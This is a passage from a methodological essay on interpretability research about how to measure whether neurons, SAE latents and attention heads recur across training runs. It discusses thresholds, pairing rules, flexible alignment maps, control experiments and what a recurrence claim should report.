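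Yet all of run A's features can be recovered from run B. Adding run B's four units and halving the result gives f₁ exactly, and applying the same matrix to all four units recovers all four features. The recurrence rate is 0% for individual units and 100% for the space they span. With more units, the individual correlations can be even smaller. For 4,096 units, as in one MLP layer of GPT-2 medium, a Hadamard matrix can reduce every correlation to about 0.016 (1/64) in absolute value.

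Real neurons are unlikely to mix this thoroughly, because the nonlinearity gives them preferred axes. Directions in the residual stream are not constrained in this way. Which percentage is more useful depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to reuse a neuron's description from run A needs a match between individual units, but one who only wants to know whether run B represents the same information can use the linear map.

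Larger parts also tend to give higher percentages. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) describes circuits that detect repeated sequences in two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C. For each model, the paper compares five circuits from different seeds, which appear to control the circuit search and not the training of the model. A part counts as consistent if it appears in at least four of the five circuits:

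| Part | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layers | 45 of 47 (96%) | 32 of 35 (91%) |
| Attention heads | 149 of 180 (83%) | 102 of 124 (82%) |
| Neurons | 3,394 of 9,461 (36%) | 3,510 of 19,233 (18%) |

The denominators include only parts that appear in at least one of the five circuits, so none of these percentages is a share of the whole model.

The 96% for MLP layers in ESM-3 is roughly the lowest result possible for circuits of this size. An average circuit contains about 46 of the 47 layers, so the five circuits have only about five omissions in total. A layer fails only if at least two circuits omit it, so at most about two layers can fail, and 45 passed. By the same reasoning, at least 125 of the 180 heads (69%) had to pass. The 36% for neurons is stronger evidence of consistency than the 96%, because the neuron circuits contain only 2.8% of the neurons in each layer on average,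 and random selections of that size would almost never agree four times out of five.

For SAEs, the researcher also chooses how many units there are. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports these matches between SAEs with different seeds:

| Latents in the SAE | Active at a time | Matched latents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

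The share of latents that match falls as the dictionary grows, but the number that match rises 38-fold. Someone who wants a high share of reproducible latents might prefer the smallest SAE, while someone who wants as many as possible would choose the largest. The largest SAE also allows twice as many active latents, so dictionary size may not explain the whole fall in share between the last two rows.

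At the other extreme, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained an SAE with only 15 latents on one layer of a seven-billion-parameter model, using five seeds. With one-to-one matching and a threshold of 0.7, an average of 93.3% of the latents matched, or 14 of 15. One more or one fewer match changes the result for a pair of SAEs by almost seven percentage points. A dictionary this small can describe only the broadest patterns in a layer, so its high match rate is little evidence of how often finer patterns recur.

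### Duplicates and the choice of partners

Imagine a layer of 100 neurons in run A, ten of which are near-duplicates that respond to commas. Run B also has 100 neurons in this layer, but only one responds to commas. None of the other neurons has a counterpart. The result depends on the pairing rule and on which run is the reference:

| Rule | Recurring neurons in run A | Recurring neurons in run B |
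|---|---|---|
| Best match, partners may be shared | 10% | 1% |
| One-to-one | 1% | 1% |

The two runs share only one function, detecting commas, which ten neurons perform in run A and one performs in run B. If several neurons can match the same partner, run A's result is ten times run B's because it counts the shared function ten times. One-to-one matching avoids this but treats nine of run A's comma neurons as failures, even though run B has a neuron with the same function. Reporting the result in both directions would reveal the imbalance. Researchers could also group near-duplicates within each run first, then count how many groups recur.

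The pairing rule matters more for neurons, which often have near-duplicates, than for SAE latents. Both SAE studies found that it made little difference for latents. One likely reason is that an SAE has a limited number of active latents per token, so using two for the same direction would waste one.

The range of the search also affects the score. When Bali and colleagues searched all layers for each head's match, instead of only the head's own layer, stability rose only slightly, and they attribute the rise to the larger number of candidates. The small rise suggests that many middle-layer heads have no close counterpart in any layer.

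### Moving the threshold

At 300,000 training steps, Nandan and colleagues counted 11.33% of GPT-2 small's neurons as universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6. The model has 36,864 neurons, so these percentages correspond to about 4,180, 2,100 and 890 neurons. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 removes almost half of the universal neurons, and raising it to 0.6 removes more than half of the rest. These counts show no clear cutoff between neurons that recur and neurons that don't, so a single percentage mostly reflects the researchers' choice of threshold.

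Comparisons within a study can be more reliable than its percentages. From 100,000 to 300,000 steps, the universal share grew by 18% of its starting value at a threshold of 0.4, and by about 20% at both 0.5 and 0.6. The conclusion that universality increases during training therefore holds at all three thresholds. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that a stricter cosine threshold lowered the share of stable latents for every type of SAE but didn't change how the types ranked.

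Some studies set a second threshold for how often a part must recur. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, call a latent stable if it has a match in at least 95% of the SAEs. Among the latents with reasonably accurate explanations, 6,547 met this threshold and another 1,053 had a match in 90–95% of the SAEs. Lowering the threshold to 90% would therefore add 16% to the number of stable latents in this group.

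### How many runs to compare

With only two runs, a researcher can't tell whether some parts always recur and others never do, or whether all parts recur equally often. Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs can separate these cases. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match each time, the share with no match in eight other SAEs would be

0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013

That is about 1.3%, or 420 of 32,768 latents, but about 35%, or some 11,500, actually had no match. Recurrence is therefore concentrated in some latents, but it isn't all-or-nothing, because 58% would have had no match if each latent either always or never had one. A simple mixture comes close to both results if 35% of latents never match and the rest have a 65% chance each time, which gives an overall match rate of about 42% (0.65 × 0.65).

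Among the same nine SAEs, about 42% of latents have a match in one other SAE, but about 65% have a match in at least one of the other eight. Adding runs can only raise the share of parts that recur at least once and lower the share that recur in every run. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher says whether it measures recurrence in one other run, in at least one of several, or in all of them.

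A small number of runs also makes parts look more reliable than they are. A part with a 75% chance of recurring in each new run will appear in four out of four other runs 32% of the time, and in eight out of eight 10% of the time. With the five GPT-2 runs, such a part would often look the same as one that always recurs. Adding more neurons or more text doesn't solve this, because the seed varies only between runs.

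The choice of reference run can matter too. Paulo and Belrose used each SAE as the reference in turn and averaged the results, and Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their main measurement with five different references. Gurnee and colleagues used only run a, so their percentages don't show how much the result depends on the reference.

### Counting parts or weighing their effects

A share of parts gives a latent that is active on ten tokens in a million the same weight as one that is active on every page. A simple alternative is to weight each latent by how often it is active. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs with 64 active latents, a stable latent was active on 0.44% of tokens on average and an unstable one on 0.18%. If 52.2% of the 16,384 latents are stable and 9.8% are unstable, an average token activates

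- 16,384 × 0.522 × 0.0044 ≈ 38 stable latents
- 16,384 × 0.098 × 0.0018 ≈ 3 unstable latents

out of 64. Unstable latents are about 10% of the dictionary but less than 5% of the activations.

Weighting latents by their effect on the model's predictions should increase the gap, because removing stable latents damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing other latents. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that stable latents carry most of the signal that matters for prediction, but their experiment compared the damage from removing random groups of latents and doesn't give the percentage of the loss that stable latents account for.

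For attention heads, the same weighting could lower the result. Bali and colleagues found that, with increasing depth, less stable heads tended to matter more than other heads in the same layer, though the tendency was weak. Suppose that a deep layer has two heads with a stability of 0.9 and two with 0.6, and that removing either of the less stable heads raises perplexity three times as much as removing either of the others. The plain average stability is 0.75, but the average weighted by effect is (0.9 × 2 + 0.6 × 6)/8, or about 0.68.

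The effects of removing parts do not add up to a fixed total, so the weighted figure is not the true fraction of the mechanism that recurs. If two redundant heads copy the same information, removing either one does not raise the loss, but removing both raises it by 1 nat. Measured one at a time, the heads account for none of the effect. If two heads work in sequence, like a previous-token head and an induction head, removing either one raises the loss by 1 nat, and removing both raises it no further. Their separate effects then add up to 200% of the effect of removing both.

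Averaging each head's contribution over both orders of removal would give each head half of the effect, whether the heads are redundant or sequential. The total would be right, but a run with redundant heads would look identical to a run with sequential ones. Any rule for dividing a joint effect among the parts involves a choice of this kind.

The weights also depend on the text and on how researchers estimate them. An average over ordinary text gives little weight to a mechanism that matters only for rare inputs, even if it is decisive for them. Fast estimates from gradients can be badly wrong. McCann used a gradient to predict the effect of ablating each of the six layers of one Pythia-70M run. The predictions had a correlation of 0.05 with the measured effects. Averaging the gradient over 32 points between the normal and ablated activations raised the correlation to 0.98. Six layers are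 too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but McCann found similar failures in all five of the small bracket-matching models, where the simple gradient's correlation ranged from −0.63 to 0.59.

### When almost anything matches

A strict criterion can miss a mechanism that two runs share, while one that is too flexible can find a match where there is none. The second error may be harder to notice because the result looks like a success.

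Suppose, for example, that a researcher uses 1,000 tokens to fit a linear map that predicts each coordinate of one run's 512-dimensional activations from those of another. Even if the activations are independent random numbers, the map will explain about 51% of the variance on those tokens (512/999) because it has so many adjustable numbers. On new tokens, it will do worse than predicting the average. A rotation is less flexible, with 130,816 adjustable numbers instead of the 262,144 in a general linear map. Renumbering the coordinates changes only their order.

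The problem becomes much worse if the map can be nonlinear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The researcher trains a reversible map that translates the network's activations into new variables, and assigns some of these to a step of the algorithm. The test then has three steps:

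1. Run the network on two inputs and translate the activations at a chosen layer.
2. Replace the variables for one step of the algorithm with their values from the other input, translate the result back, and let the network finish.
3. Check whether the network's output is what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of replacements that succeed. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the task. The proof assumes that the network solves the task, its layers lose no information about the input, every layer can produce every possible output, the possible inputs can be listed, and the algorithm's steps can fit the order of the layers.

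They also trained such maps on the indirect object identification task, in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect even for models with random weights. In the 410M model, an eight-layer map succeeded at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

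An untrained model can't identify the indirect object, but its activations still differ from sentence to sentence. A powerful map can compute the answer from these differences and then produce activations that lead to the right output, so the map performs the task instead of the model. Researchers who used such maps to compare two training runs could conclude that both runs use the same algorithm when neither does.

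Sutter and colleagues measured the accuracy on held-out test examples, so using held-out data doesn't by itself prevent this error. Their theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find the map or that it will work on new inputs. On a simpler task, even their nonlinear maps stayed near 50% accuracy for one of the three algorithms they tested. They attribute this to the maps' limited size.

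Linear maps gave more sensible results. In the 410M model, their accuracy rose with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. This is a good reason to prefer them for comparing runs. However, a linear map will miss information that a model represents nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

A loose functional definition can cause the same kind of error without any map. If a test for a type of head has an independent 1% chance of a false positive on each head, a Pythia-14M run, with 24 heads, has a 21% chance of at least one false positive. A Pythia-410M run, with 384 heads, has a 98% chance. If researchers check only whether each run contains at least one such head, the mechanism will seem universal in the larger model even if no run actually has it.

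### Controls for both kinds of error

Some controls check whether a procedure can find a match that is certainly there, and others check whether it can reject one that is not:

| Control | Procedure | What a bad result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled copy | Reorder or rotate a copy of one run, then match it to the original | The procedure misses parts that are identical |
| Altered copy | Change a known function in a copy, then compare it with the original | The criterion accepts different mechanisms |
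| Untrained models | Repeat the whole procedure on models with random weights | The architecture or the map produces the matches |
| Shuffled data | Compare one run's activations on one text with the other run's on a different text of the same length | General statistics of the activations produce the matches |
| Held-out text | Fit the map on some documents and test it on others | The map fits accidents of the sample |
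| Transferred intervention | Translate an intervention from one run to the other and compare its effects | The matched parts look alike but have different effects |

Paulo and Belrose justify one-to-one matching with the idea of a relabelled copy. McCann made an altered copy of the bracket model by averaging the output weights for neighbouring bracket depths, such as 0 and 1. The copy's divergence from the correct outputs was 977 times as large as the original's, so the output test easily detected the change. A harder trial of that test would use a copy with an altered mechanism but almost the same outputs.

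Researchers should repeat every step on the untrained models, including fitting a new map. A map reused from the trained models will probably fail on the untrained ones, but that failure won't show whether a new map could have succeeded. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained new SAEs on an untrained GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply. When Sutter and colleagues fitted new nonlinear maps to untrained models, the maps still succeeded.

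The most direct test is to carry an intervention from one run to another. McCann tried this on the bracket models with steering vectors from the reference run. The results varied widely, although the runs shared the same frozen output weights:

| Direction | Result in the other runs |
|---|---|
| Bracket depth | Almost the same effect, 1.02 times as large at one strength |
| Whether the string is already invalid | About four times the strength needed for the same effect |
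| Signal for closing brackets | 8.43 times the effect at one strength |

The shared output weights fix the direction for depth, which probably explains why that vector transferred so well. McCann added all three vectors without rotating them, so the poor results for the other two may reflect different coordinates rather than different mechanisms. A test to separate these explanations would translate each vector with a map fitted on other text, add it to the second run, and compare its effect with that of a random vector of the same length. The vector should change the same predictions in both runs, in the same direction and by the same amount.

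Ablation can serve the same purpose. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark for methods that pair SAE latents. It evaluates the methods by the effects of ablating the paired latents and of substituting one for the other.

### What a recurrence claim should state

The claim that 1–5% of neurons are universal is easy to remember but leaves out most of the criterion. For GPT-2 medium, a fuller version would be: "In five runs with different seeds, 1.23% of the 98,304 neurons in run a had best matches in the other four runs that exceeded those for random mixtures by more than 0.5 in correlation, on average. We used 100 million tokens of the Pile, searched all layers and let neurons share partners." Readers would still need the results at other thresholds and with other reference runs, and a test of whether matched neurons have the same effect. A complete report would give the following,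 in this order:

1. What the seed changed: the starting weights, the data order, the analysis tool or a combination of these.
2. The number of independent runs, which of them served as the reference, and any runs left out.
3. The type of part, the total number in each run, and whether this total includes inactive parts.
4. The similarity score or functional definition, and the text used to compute it.
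5. The pairing rule, the layers searched, and the result in both directions.
6. Any alignment map, how flexible it is, and its performance on held-out text.
7. The score when there is no real correspondence, and the score for repeated analyses of a single run.
8. The result over a range of thresholds, with the reason for any threshold chosen in advance.
9. The share of parts that recur in one other run, in at least one, and in all of them.
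10. The share of parts and their measured effect on prediction, as separate figures, with the method of ablation.
11. Whether interventions on matched parts have the same effects in both runs.
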